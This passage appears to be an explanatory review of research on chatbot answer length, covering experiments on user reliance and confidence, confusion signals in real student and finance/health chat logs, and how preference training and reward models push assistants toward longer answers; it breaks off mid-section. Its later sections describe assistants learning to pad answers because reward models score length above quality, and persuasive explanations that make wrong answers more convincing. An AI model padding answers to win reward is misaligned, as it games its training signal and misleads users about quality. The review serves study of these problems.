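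Getting better at telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones did not help people choose better answers themselves. On the multiple-choice questions, they agreed with the chatbot 82 per cent of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the chatbot was right on 39 per cent of those questions. They could sometimes tell that an answer was doubtful, but didn't know enough to choose a better one.

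Developers have long since replaced these models with better ones. Steyvers and colleagues also deliberately included many questions that the models often got wrong. GPT-4o correctly answered 63 per cent of the trivia questions that participants saw, but 85 per cent of the 5,000 from which the researchers chose them. People who ask a current assistant ordinary questions will see fewer wrong answers, so their trust will more often be justified. The finding about length may remain true for longer, because it depends on how people read as well as on how good the model is.

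### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people give better answers when a chatbot explains itself. They asked 308 American adults eight obscure two-option questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional chatbot called Theta answered half of the questions correctly. Each answer came with an explanation of up to 180 words, three links to sources, both or neither.

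| What came with Theta's answer | People correct when Theta was right | People correct when Theta was wrong | Confidence when Theta was wrong (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 4.92 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 5.47 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 5.43 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 5.61 |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong, and half of the explanations supported a wrong answer. People also rated how well each response justified its answer. Responses with an explanation but no sources averaged 5.52 out of 7 when Theta was right and 5.51 when it was wrong.

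Assistants can still have good reason to explain themselves. If a chatbot is right nine times out of ten and people respond to it as they did to Theta, adding an explanation would raise the share of correct final answers from about 63 to 72 per cent. The explanation would help by making people more likely to believe a chatbot that is usually right, but it would also make them slightly worse at catching its mistakes.

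Sources were the only addition that clearly helped people when Theta was wrong, although they too made people more confident. The links that Kim and colleagues provided were real and mostly accurate, unlike some chatbots' sources. Most people, 189 of the 308, never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked were correct 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for people who had links but did not click. People chose whether to click, so some of this gap may reflect how careful they were.

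An explanation can also contain evidence that its conclusion is false. Theta wrongly answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, but its explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million, roughly half of South America's total of about 430 million. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves like this. People accepted 70 per cent of those wrong answers, compared with 83 per cent when the explanation was consistent. The contradictions helped, but most people missed them or accepted the answer anyway. Kim and colleagues did not plant these contradictions, so the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

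A newer study, *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), found a similar problem when people checked AI answers against a document. People who also had an explanation written by a language model accepted more of the AI's answers and missed more of its errors than people who had only the document. They did not trust the explanation more than the document, but having it seemed to make them trust the AI that produced the answers.

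Neither study varied the length of the explanations. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) provides some evidence against a simple effect of length. Its chatbot's answers were 21 words longer when tailored to the user, but users' confidence did not change more when the answers were longer. However, tailoring also made the answers easier to read, and the study could not separate the effects of length and readability. The 21-word difference is also small compared with the 40 to 80 words between long and short explanations in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues.

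### Is there an ideal length?

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* that medium-length explanations may be best for helping people catch mistakes. They asked 24 professionals to judge 15 outputs from GPT-5, each a short analysis of a critical-thinking problem followed by a yes-or-no conclusion. One problem was whether a statement about free speech in modern democracies assumes that free speech has not always been important in a democracy. GPT-5 reasoned that it doesn't, because the statement says nothing about history.

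Eight of the outputs were correct. In the other seven, Friedman and colleagues kept the reasoning but made the conclusion wrong, so a careful reader could notice the mismatch. They sorted the outputs into three groups by length and estimated how likely people were to judge each kind correctly. The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent intervals, which show roughly how far the true figure could be from the estimate.

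| Length of output | Correct judgement when GPT-5's conclusion was wrong | Correct judgement when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 72% (53–85%) |
| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 81% (72–88%) |
| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 80% (54–93%) |

The intervals for wrong outputs are wide and overlap. If the three estimates are independent, a rough calculation from the intervals gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the difference between medium and short outputs and about 0.07 for medium and long ones. The evidence that long outputs are worse than medium ones is therefore weak, even before correcting for multiple comparisons.

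The bigger problem is that each question came with only one output, so an output's length was tied to its subject. Only seven outputs were wrong, which leaves two or three for each of the three lengths. If the medium group happened to include two easy-to-spot mistakes, medium outputs would look better even if length made no difference. The statistical model allowed some questions to be harder than others, but it can't reliably separate the effect of length from the effect of two or three particular questions. Each person made 15 judgements, but Friedman and colleagues do not describe a similar allowance for differences between people, so the intervals may be too narrow.

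The outputs in this experiment were also short enough that even the long ones would be ordinary in a chat window. They ranged from 42 to 150 words, while Kim and colleagues got answers of 48 to 213 words from ChatGPT before they asked it for a single paragraph.

Friedman and colleagues recommend that future experiments compare outputs of about 50, 100 and 150 words that contain the same information. That would test length more fairly, but the extra words would have to be repetition or padding. The comparison would not show what happens when a longer answer adds background or an example, as assistants' longer answers usually do.

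The clearest result is that people did badly at spotting the wrong conclusions, even though the correct reasoning was in front of them. They did no better than random guessing, which would be right half of the time, with medium outputs, and worse with the others. Some noticed the contradiction, including one who wrote that "there is a switch at the end", but many seem to have accepted the conclusion because the steps before it looked sound.

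### Predicting a chatbot's next answer

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran something close to a transfer test, except that people predicted what a chatbot would say rather than what was true. The 28 participants saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer to it and a related follow-up question. They guessed how GPT-4 had answered the follow-up and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then did this again after also seeing GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

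Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, while accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. That is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance. Confidence may have risen partly because people always saw the explanation after they had already done the task once. A comparison group that repeated the task without explanations would have shown how much practice contributed.

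Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also applied to the follow-up question, and less when the follow-up changed the situation. For example, a question about whether the king of France visited Berlin could be followed by one about whether a president would visit if France had one instead of a king. On follow-ups like this, people were right 36 per cent of the time without an explanation and 40 per cent with one, both worse than guessing.

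Some explanations contained a plausible detail that led people to abandon a correct prediction. After reading a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs, one person concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Similarly, a reader misled by the fact about calcium chloride would probably predict that sugar can't melt ice.

Hong and Roth also gave the task to two language models acting as judges. Explanations raised the stronger judge's score by about 15 points and the weaker judge's by about 30, far more than they helped people. The judges also had to decide whether they had enough information to make a prediction, so the tasks were not identical. But on the questions that people answered, judge and human predictions matched only about 60 per cent of the time. A developer who used a language model to estimate how much an explanation helps readers could therefore be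 much too optimistic.

### Confidence is not comprehension

None of these experiments measured whether people learned the subject. Someone can correctly judge that the chatbot was right about the carts and still know nothing about momentum. Steyvers and colleagues and Kim and colleagues asked people to answer questions, but the chatbot had just answered the same questions, so people could be correct by copying it.

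Misplaced confidence might still make learning harder. When Theta gave a wrong answer with no explanation or sources, 65 per cent of people wrote a follow-up question, compared with only 28 per cent when it gave an explanation but no sources. Kim and colleagues did not test whether people respond the same way to a correct answer they have misunderstood. If they do, a longer explanation could make them less likely to ask a question that would clear up the misunderstanding.

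A direct test would randomly give people shorter or longer chatbot answers and then measure what they understood. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have done exactly this. In July 2026, *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions*, a study of tutoring conversations, still called for experiments that vary length and concrete elaboration separately. The 2025 comparison between long machine-written explanations and brief expert ones comes close because it tested learning, but the explanations differed in author as well as length.

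Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Cues, Cognitive Load, and Social Fatigue*, did vary length experimentally, comparing long and short chatbot dialogues that contained a lot of information or a little. They asked people whether they intended to stop using the chatbot. Longer dialogues and more information each made people more likely to want to stop, apparently because they found the chatbot mentally tiring. This is a counterexample to the idea that people always prefer more text, but the experiment didn't test comprehension. It also measured information by the nouns in the dialogue, so an irrelevant line, such as the one about salaries in an answer about ice, would count as information.

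Other experiments tested learning but varied something other than answer length. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, randomly gave some undergraduates access to ordinary AI tools while they studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay. On a test without AI, students who had been given access scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and the gain was still there a week later. Chatbots can therefore help people learn with answers of their usual length, but the experiment did not test whether shorter or longer answers would have helped more.

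In *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement* (2025), students took notes with different amounts of help from AI. Fully automatic notes were the easiest to use and took the least mental effort, but students who had them understood the material worst. An intermediate amount of help led to better results, and Friedman and colleagues based their prediction about medium-length explanations partly on this study. But it is weak evidence about explanation length, because an assistant that takes notes for someone does work for them, while one that gives a longer answer usually leaves them with more to read.

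*ReLay* (2026) tested how well 50 people understood AI-written plain-language summaries of research, presented either as fixed text or with a chatbot to discuss them. On average, people exchanged about seven messages with the chatbot per summary. Those who exchanged more messages did not improve significantly more in comprehension than those who exchanged fewer. But people chose how much to chat, and those who were struggling may have asked more questions.

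Experiments on length also have to prevent people from looking up the answers. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025) followed three pilot studies, and in one of them participants could see the text while they answered questions about it. When the texts were long, participants seemed to just search for the right sentence, so the researchers shortened the texts for the main study. If people can still see a chatbot's answer during the test, a longer answer may lower their scores because the relevant sentence is harder to find, even if they understood it just as well.

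## Signs of confusion in real conversations with chatbots

People who use a chatbot outside a laboratory aren't tested afterwards, so researchers have to judge from what they type next whether they understood. Two large studies from 2026 used this approach to examine whether longer replies go with more confusion. Longer replies did go with more confusion in conversations with students, but reply length had no consistent relation to difficulty in conversations about money and health.

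### Students who were still confused

In July 2026, Shayla Sharmin and three colleagues published *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions*, which uses StudyChat, a public collection of 16,851 exchanges between 203 students and a chatbot. McNichols, Ikram and Lan collected the exchanges in a university course on artificial intelligence (*The StudyChat Dataset*, 2025). The students got help with programming assignments from GPT-4o mini, which had no instructions to act as a teacher.

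A second language model labelled a student's message as confused if the student repeated a question, rephrased the same difficulty or made the same error again. Messages that opened a new topic did not count, so every case begins with a student who has already had a reply and is still stuck. Sharmin and colleagues found 1,718 such cases, from 152 students, and looked at the chatbot's next reply and what the student wrote after it.

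Suppose a student asks a chatbot what a heuristic is, then responds to the answer with "But what does the heuristic actually do?" The chatbot replies with 440 words, about the average in these cases. Her next message counts as understanding if she writes "Got it", as renewed confusion if she asks the same thing again, and probably as neither if she asks to see an example in Python. In the real data, 443 messages showed renewed confusion, 201 showed understanding, and 1,074, or more than 60 per cent, showed neither.

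Users showed signs of understanding after 16.2 per cent of the shortest quarter of replies, but after only 6.1 per cent of the longest quarter. They showed renewed confusion after 20.8 per cent of the shortest and 30.1 per cent of the longest.

Sharmin and colleagues give their main results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another. Understanding followed 21.1 per cent of replies that contained an analogy, comparison or example, and 11.2 per cent of the others. So:

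odds ratio = (0.211 / 0.789) / (0.112 / 0.888) ≈ 2.1

The odds that a student's next message showed understanding were about twice as high when the chatbot's reply contained an analogy, comparison or example. This remained true after Sharmin and colleagues allowed for the reply's length and encouraging language. But only 90 replies contained an analogy, comparison or example, so the result depends on 19 messages that showed understanding. Encouraging language had no clear association with what students wrote next.

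Each extra 100 words in a reply was associated with 20 per cent lower odds of understanding and 10 per cent higher odds of renewed confusion. Starting from the average rates, another 100 words would lower the chance of understanding only from 11.7 to about 9.6 per cent, and raise the chance of renewed confusion only from 25.8 to about 27.7 per cent.

### When a change of topic counts as understanding

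In ordinary conversation, people who understand something usually move on without saying so. Sharmin and colleagues therefore also counted a message as understanding if the student started a new topic without showing confusion. They describe this as an indirect sign that the difficulty was over, and accept that the student might instead have postponed the problem or given up.

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed about 250,000 conversations with Claude and found that some users gave up on an unresolved problem and switched to an unrelated request. Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026), in *MonitrLLM*, quote a student who "got frustrated and then just resorted to simple tasks".

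A longer reply could also lower this measure without confusing anyone. If a reply mentions five functions, the student has five things to ask about. A sensible question about any of them keeps her on the same topic, which makes her less likely to be counted as having understood. The result for renewed confusion avoids this problem, but that association is weaker.

Changes of topic also had the lowest agreement between the labelling model and two human annotators. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, the model scored about 0.66 for changes of topic and more than 0.9 for confusion. Sharmin and colleagues report only the combined total for understanding, so it is unclear how many of the 201 cases were changes of topic.

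### Repeated requests about money and health

In September 2026, Wang, Bilal and Zaman published their study of about 84,000 conversations, roughly half about finance and half about health. Paid volunteers in the United States had shared their chat histories from July to October 2025. Nearly all the conversations were with ChatGPT, and the rest with Gemini.

Wang and colleagues looked for two signs of difficulty:

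- *Repeated requests*: a program compared the wording of each message with the user's earlier messages in the conversation, and flagged close matches.
- *Requests for clarification*: a trained classifier looked for messages such as "I don't get your answer". Questions about the subject itself, such as "what does this term mean", did not count.

The program misses people who ask again in completely different words, and it may mistake people who change one detail of a request to get a second answer for confused users. The classifier may have partly learned to recognise GPT-5.5's style, because GPT-5.5 wrote 78 per cent of the training messages that expressed trouble understanding the chatbot, while real users wrote all the ordinary ones. Its almost perfect score on examples held back from the same set does not rule this out.

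For each conversation, Wang and colleagues averaged the length, formatting, vocabulary variety and readability of the chatbot's replies that came before the first sign of trouble. They calculated readability from the length of words and sentences. They also averaged information density, the ratio of nouns, verbs and adjectives to words like "the" and "of". For example, "Index funds reduce risk" is denser than "One of the things that an index fund can do for you is to reduce the risk".

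Longer replies went with fewer repeated requests in both subjects. The odds ratio was about 0.997 per word, or roughly 0.74 per 100 words, which means about a quarter lower odds for every 100 extra words. For requests for clarification, the printed odds ratio was 1.00 per word, but because of rounding, the figure for 100 words could be anywhere from about 0.61 to 1.65.

The relation between length and difficulty also changed with other features of the reply:

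| Feature of the reply | Sign of difficulty | How the pattern changed with length | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied vocabulary | Repeated requests | Went with fewer repeats in short replies, but this advantage faded in longer ones | Finance and health |
| Information density | Requests for clarification | Longer replies went with more requests if dense, and fewer if not | Finance |
| Readability | Requests for clarification | Longer replies went with more requests if easy to read, and fewer if hard to read | Finance |

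The two signs of difficulty sometimes conflicted. In health conversations, users repeated their requests more often but asked for clarification less often when replies had more headings, bullet points and bold text. A developer who tracked only one of these signs could reach the wrong conclusion about formatting.

### A budget for complexity

Wang and colleagues propose that a reply has a "conversational complexity budget", meaning that readers can cope with a reply that is demanding in one way if it is undemanding in others. Readers may manage a dense answer if it is short, or a long answer if its sentences carry little information, but an answer that is both long and dense may be too much. The idea builds on cognitive load theory. Wang and colleagues did not measure anyone's mental capacity, and they describe the budget as a way of thinking about their results.

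The findings on vocabulary and information density fit the budget idea, but the readability finding is harder to reconcile with it. Hard language in a long reply should use the most budget, yet in finance it was the easy-to-read replies that went with more misunderstanding as they grew longer. Wang and colleagues suggest that short words and sentences can still contain many ideas and qualifications. They can, but this makes a readability score a poor measure of how much of the budget a reply uses. To test the idea, researchers would have to specify in advance which combinations of features should be too much for readers.

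Requests for clarification also varied with people's goals. Finance conversations in which people wanted to learn about a subject had about 2.6 times the odds of such a request as other finance conversations. Conversations that included a simple look-up had about 25 per cent lower odds. An instruction to keep every answer short might suit someone who wants today's mortgage rate, but it could remove a step that someone needs when learning how mortgages work.

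### Follow-up questions and silence

A follow-up message is a reasonable warning sign, but often a false alarm. Ojewale and colleagues asked college students to submit ChatGPT conversations and say how each had gone. In the 194 conversations analysed, students reported failure in 30 per cent of those with follow-ups and 12 per cent of those without. Failed conversations contained about six messages from the student on average, and successful ones about three. The students chose which conversations to submit, so the sample may not be typical.

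Difficulty can also be useful. Using a language model, Shao and colleagues found moments that slowed users down in about half of the conversations they studied. When users responded by asking for simpler output, 80 per cent of these moments led to something productive, such as clarification or learning.

In the StudyChat data, students who asked more conceptual questions did better on the first exam in one semester. This is weak evidence that such questions are a good sign, because McNichols and colleagues tested up to about 700 relationships between kinds of message and course marks. They found 20 statistically significant relationships, fewer than the about 35 expected by chance alone.

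Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, give another reason to be careful with the same data. Students most often asked the chatbot to write something else after it gave a complete solution, and most often asked a conceptual question after it gave an explanation. Yet knowing how much help the chatbot had given added little to predictions of exam scores. A student's next message may therefore reflect the kind of reply she got more than what she learned.

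Even satisfaction is hard to judge from a person's next message. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) used 824 messages from people who had marked which ChatGPT replies dissatisfied them. About 18 per cent of the messages followed such a reply, so a program that flagged messages at random would be right about 18 per cent of the time. The best methods averaged about 33 per cent. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found feedback in more than half of users' later messages in long chats, but reported mixed results from using it to improve a model.

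When a user doesn't reply, it is also hard to tell whether they understood the answer. In a small study, *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), people were more likely to scan longer answers for relevant information, although they tended to say they valued the length. Someone who skims an answer and misses the main point may not know there is anything to ask about.

People also ask less when they have to wait. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied a French government website where visitors compare chatbots. They used delays caused by busy servers to separate the effect of waiting from that of the answer's content. Each doubling of the wait for the first answers lowered the chance of a second question by 1.3 percentage points. Longer replies take longer to write, so a small part of the drop in repeated requests could come from impatience.

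### Why the results for length differ

The students in the StudyChat cases were already stuck, while most people in the finance and health conversations probably were not. A long reply may help an ordinary user by also answering her next question, but someone stuck on one point may have more trouble finding that point in 600 words than in 200. Both results could then be right, although neither study tested this explanation.

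A difference in method may matter more. Sharmin and colleagues looked at the message immediately after each reply. Wang and colleagues looked at whether a conversation ever contained a repeated request, without adjusting for the number of messages. Someone who leaves after one long answer has no chance to repeat a request, unlike someone who has 20 short exchanges. This could make long replies look helpful even if they had no effect. The StudyChat result is therefore better evidence about what happens after a long reply, at least for students who are already confused.

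### Harder questions draw longer answers

The biggest problem with the StudyChat result is that a hard question can lead to both a longer reply and more confusion, even if the length doesn't cause the confusion.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 easy questions and 1,000 hard ones, people stay confused after 10 per cent of the easy questions and 40 per cent of the hard ones, however long the reply is. The chatbot gives long replies to 200 of the easy questions and 800 of the hard ones.

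| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Still confused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short replies | 800 | 200 | 80 + 80 = 160 (16%) |
| Long replies | 200 | 800 | 20 + 320 = 340 (34%) |

Long replies now seem to double the rate of confusion, although shortening them would help nobody.

Models tend to write more when a question is harder. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025), one model's answers to maths problems grew from about 2,300 tokens (words or pieces of words) on an easy set to 3,100 on a harder one, although answers to the hardest problems were often shorter. *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (2024) found that models were also less certain when they gave longer answers. A long reply may therefore confuse someone because it is wrong or evasive, which shortening it would not fix.

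Sharmin and colleagues acknowledge that difficult questions may have drawn longer replies, and their statistical models did not adjust for difficulty. Wang and colleagues adjusted for the topic and the kind of request, but similar requests can still differ in difficulty, such as "What is a bond?" and "Why do bond prices fall when interest rates rise?" Even after these adjustments, the odds of a repeated request were about four times as high in conversations with Gemini as in those with ChatGPT. Users chose their own chatbot, so this doesn't show that Gemini was worse, but it suggests that the statistical models left out something important.

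The apparent benefit of analogies and examples could have a similar cause. A chatbot may be more likely to offer an analogy when a student asks about a concept than when she asks why her program crashes. She can say "I see" as soon as she has read the explanation of a concept, but she has to run the corrected program before she knows whether it works.

Researchers can solve this problem by choosing at random who gets the longer reply, as in the experiments on confidence. When a student is confused, the chatbot could write a long reply, remove the extra material to make a second version, and show the student one of the two. Hard questions would be about equally common in both groups, so a difference in understanding would be due to the extra material. Because both versions would come from the same reply, neither group would get a less accurate answer. Researchers could add or remove an example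 separately to see whether it helps in a short reply, a long one or both.

Chen and colleagues show that a public website can randomise which answer a visitor sees. When a visitor entered a question that a chatbot had already answered, the site chose at random between a new answer that appeared gradually and a stored one that appeared all at once. In votes that picked a winner, the same stored texts won 57 per cent of the time when they had appeared gradually and 29 per cent when they had appeared at once. Voters also called the texts less complete and more often incorrect when they appeared at once. An experiment on length would therefore have to display both versions in the same way, and it should test understanding with a question instead of relying on what the person types next.

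## Whether training on preferences makes answers longer

Developers train assistants partly on people's choices between answers. If people prefer longer answers, even slightly, training can make an assistant's answers consistently longer. In experiments with open models, training on preferences has usually made answers longer, sometimes twice as long, partly because the scores that guide training rise with length itself. It is much less clear how much of the added text is extraneous detail.

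### From choices to scores

Preference training usually starts with a model that can already answer questions, because its developers have trained it on demonstrations (example answers for it to imitate). It then has three steps:

1. *Collect choices.* The model writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one. Developers gather thousands of such pairs.
2. *Train a reward model.* A *reward model* reads a question and an answer and gives the answer a score, called the reward. Training adjusts the reward model until the chosen answers tend to score higher than the rejected ones.
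3. *Change the assistant.* The assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to read these new answers.

The second step needs a rule that connects scores with choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), then:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

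When two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73 per cent chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88 per cent chance.

Suppose a reward model adds 0.2 for every 100 words. Two answers are equally good, but one is 300 words longer, so it leads by 0.6:

P(longer answer wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−0.6) ≈ 0.65

The longer answer should win about 65 per cent of comparisons, although it is no better.

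A reward model can learn to favor longer answers even if no rater likes length for its own sake. Raters may choose longer answers because these more often include a step that the reader needs. Length is then an easy way to predict which answer raters chose, and the reward model may keep rewarding length even when the extra words contain no such step.

The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that one score can measure how good an answer is for everyone. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in their survey of training methods, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, that raters have different preferences, which choices between two answers can't fully reveal. An engineer might reject the answer about salt and ice that includes the molecule count, while a child might choose it. Unless the question shows who is asking, the reward model can only learn a compromise between their preferences.

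### How a small bonus becomes a long answer

A rater only chooses between the two answers on offer, but training searches for whatever scores highest. Suppose that the best answer to some question has 200 words, and that quality falls slowly at first and then faster as the answer grows. The reward model adds its bonus of 0.2 per 100 words:

| Length in words | Quality | Bonus compared with 200 words | Total reward |
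|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 300 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 1.15 |
| 400 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 1.25 |
| 500 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 1.30 |
| 600 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 700 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 |

Up to 500 words, each extra 100 words lowers quality by less than the 0.2 bonus for length, so a longer answer gets a higher reward. Beyond 500 words, the loss in quality exceeds the bonus. Training therefore pushes the assistant towards 500-word answers, although people who judged only by quality would prefer the 200-word answer to the 500-word one in about 57 per cent of comparisons.

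Developers normally restrain this search by penalising the assistant for drifting too far from the starting model. A number called β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. Raheja and Pochhi give the result that training would reach if it worked perfectly:

new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(reward / β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β at 0.1, a lead of 0.6 makes the longer of two equally good answers about 400 times as likely, relative to the shorter one, as it was before training. The same lead would make the longer answer win only 65 per cent of comparisons, so training turns a modest preference for length into a nearly consistent one.

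The same formula also gives the average length. Suppose the lengths of the starting model's answers follow a bell curve with a mean of 200 words and a standard deviation of 100, and that length makes no difference to quality. With β at 0.1, the bonus would raise the average to 400 words. With a stronger penalty, at 0.5, the average would rise only to 240. A modest bias can therefore double the length of answers, although real training doesn't reach this ideal result.

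### Training without a reward model

*Direct preference optimization*, or DPO, skips the reward model and trains the assistant on the chosen and rejected answers themselves. It turns the formula above around and treats the assistant's own probabilities as a score:

implied reward = β × log(new probability / old probability)

Training then adjusts the assistant so that the implied rewards make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible under the Bradley–Terry model. If raters chose longer answers slightly more often, the assistant can fit their choices better by making long answers more likely. It can learn this bias even though there is no separate reward model to inspect.

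Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a slight preference for longer answers in the training data can make a model's answers much longer. In one of their datasets, of conversations with an assistant, the chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. That difference of about 5 per cent is far smaller than the standard deviation of about 74 tokens. After DPO, a small model's answers were on average about twice as long as those in the data. The same happened with summaries of Reddit posts, where the chosen summaries averaged 37.9 tokens and the rejected ones 35.2. Answers grew more when β was smaller, as the formula predicts.

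Direct preference optimization (DPO) may itself also make answers longer. A model calculates an answer's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, so long answers have much lower probabilities than short ones. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) argue in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* that, as a result, DPO mainly makes the chosen answer more likely when that answer is longer, but mainly makes the rejected answer less likely when the rejected one is longer. Making a long answer less likely doesn't necessarily make short answers more common.

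This derivation is less conclusive than it looks, because it measures the push on each answer in raw probabilities. In log-probabilities, which the DPO formula uses, the push is equally strong on both answers. Length could still matter, because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, and a longer answer has more tokens for training to adjust. When Liu and colleagues gave less weight to the longer answer's extra tokens, models wrote answers 10 to 40 per cent shorter than with ordinary DPO. The weight given to those tokens therefore seems to affect length, whatever the exact reason.

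### How much of the early improvement was length

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of the improvement in reward came from length. They trained versions of Llama, an open model from Meta, on three sets of preferences. The first had human choices between answers to general questions, the second had technical questions from Stack Exchange with upvotes as the preferences, and the third had conversations with preferences generated by a language model.

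Longer answers could have had higher rewards because they were better in other ways. The researchers therefore grouped answers by length into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each band. A gain within a band could not come from a large change in length.

| | General questions | Technical questions | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
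| Average length after training (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the gain in reward left within bands | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| How often the longer answer won in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

On general questions, almost all of the gain came from longer answers, and only 2 per cent came from other changes. That figure is uncertain because few answers from before and after training were similar in length. With a stronger penalty on drift from the starting model, the lengths overlapped more, but the share from other changes still rose to only 15 per cent. That share may be higher for technical questions partly because the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit.

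The last two rows suggest that the reward models favoured longer answers more strongly than the raters did. Raters chose the longer answer to general questions only 55.7 per cent of the time, yet rewards correlated strongly with length. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models still gave similar scores to both answers in most of the pairs they trained on. When the scores were far apart, the longer answer usually scored higher, even in pairs where raters had chosen the shorter one.

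The researchers then removed the reward model and rewarded answers only for being close to a target length, which was longer than the starting model's average. This did about as well as ordinary training with a reward model, which had itself been trained on thousands of preferences. Language models imitating human raters preferred the length-trained answers to the starting model's in 56, 59 and 64 per cent of comparisons on the three datasets, compared with 58, 58 and 63 per cent for ordinary training.

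The judges may have favoured length, but that can't fully explain the result. For general questions, Singhal and colleagues also had the starting model write eight answers and picked the longest. These answers averaged 141 tokens, compared with 118 for the model with the length-only reward, but won only 48 per cent of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty on drift discouraged repetition, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach its target. Some of the added text may therefore have been useful.

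### Where reward models and people disagree

A fairer test of length bias holds the content of an answer fixed and changes only its length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) came close to this with 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. GPT-4o wrote an answer to each question, then rewrote it with instructions to make it longer and change nothing else. It then shortened the long version, so both answers in the final pair were rewrites.

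Three people compared the answers in each pair. In the 89 pairs left after excluding ties and completely split votes, the majority preferred the longer answer 33.7 per cent of the time, while four reward models scored it higher 60.1 per cent of the time on average. The models therefore gave higher scores for some additions that most raters thought made the answer worse.

But the raters often disagreed with one another. The agreement that Bharadwaj and colleagues report implies that all three made the same choice in only about one pair in six. The longer answers also sometimes added information. In the paper's example, the longer version of a sentence about the benefits of exercise added jogging, 30 minutes a day and the hormone cortisol, but in much heavier wording. Raters may have disliked the wording more than the added facts.

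Another of their tests compared an in-depth explanation of one aspect of a topic with an answer of about the same length that touched on many aspects without explaining them. Reward models scored the broad answer higher in about 61 per cent of pairs, and they disagreed with the majority of human raters in more than half. The raters for this test were three of the paper's authors, and the questions were about language-processing research, so other readers might judge differently. But the result suggests that reward models can favour unneeded background even when it doesn't make the answer longer.

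Newer reward models don't all favour length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five on school maths problems. They had a language model solve each problem many times, then kept one correct and one incorrect solution. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The model then rewrote the correct solutions with more explanation, which raised their average length to 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

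| Reward model | Correct solution is concise | Correct solution is verbose |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The oldest reward model did no better than guessing unless the correct solution was much longer than the incorrect one. The other four did well with concise solutions but often scored a verbose correct solution below an incorrect one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect.

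The instructions for the verbose rewrite were to give each step in detail, so some of the added text could be useful to a child learning arithmetic. A reward model that scores the longer version lower isn't necessarily penalizing extraneous detail, and a bias against length can be as bad for a beginner as a bias towards it.

### Twice as long in 2026

Training with a reward model can make chat answers longer even if that reward model gives lower scores to long maths solutions. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, used one of the five reward models, Skywork-Llama-8B, to train two open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with a common algorithm called group relative policy optimization. For each question, the model being trained writes a group of answers (eight here), and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average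 rewards less likely.

They also tried a corrected method that multiplied each reward by a length factor:

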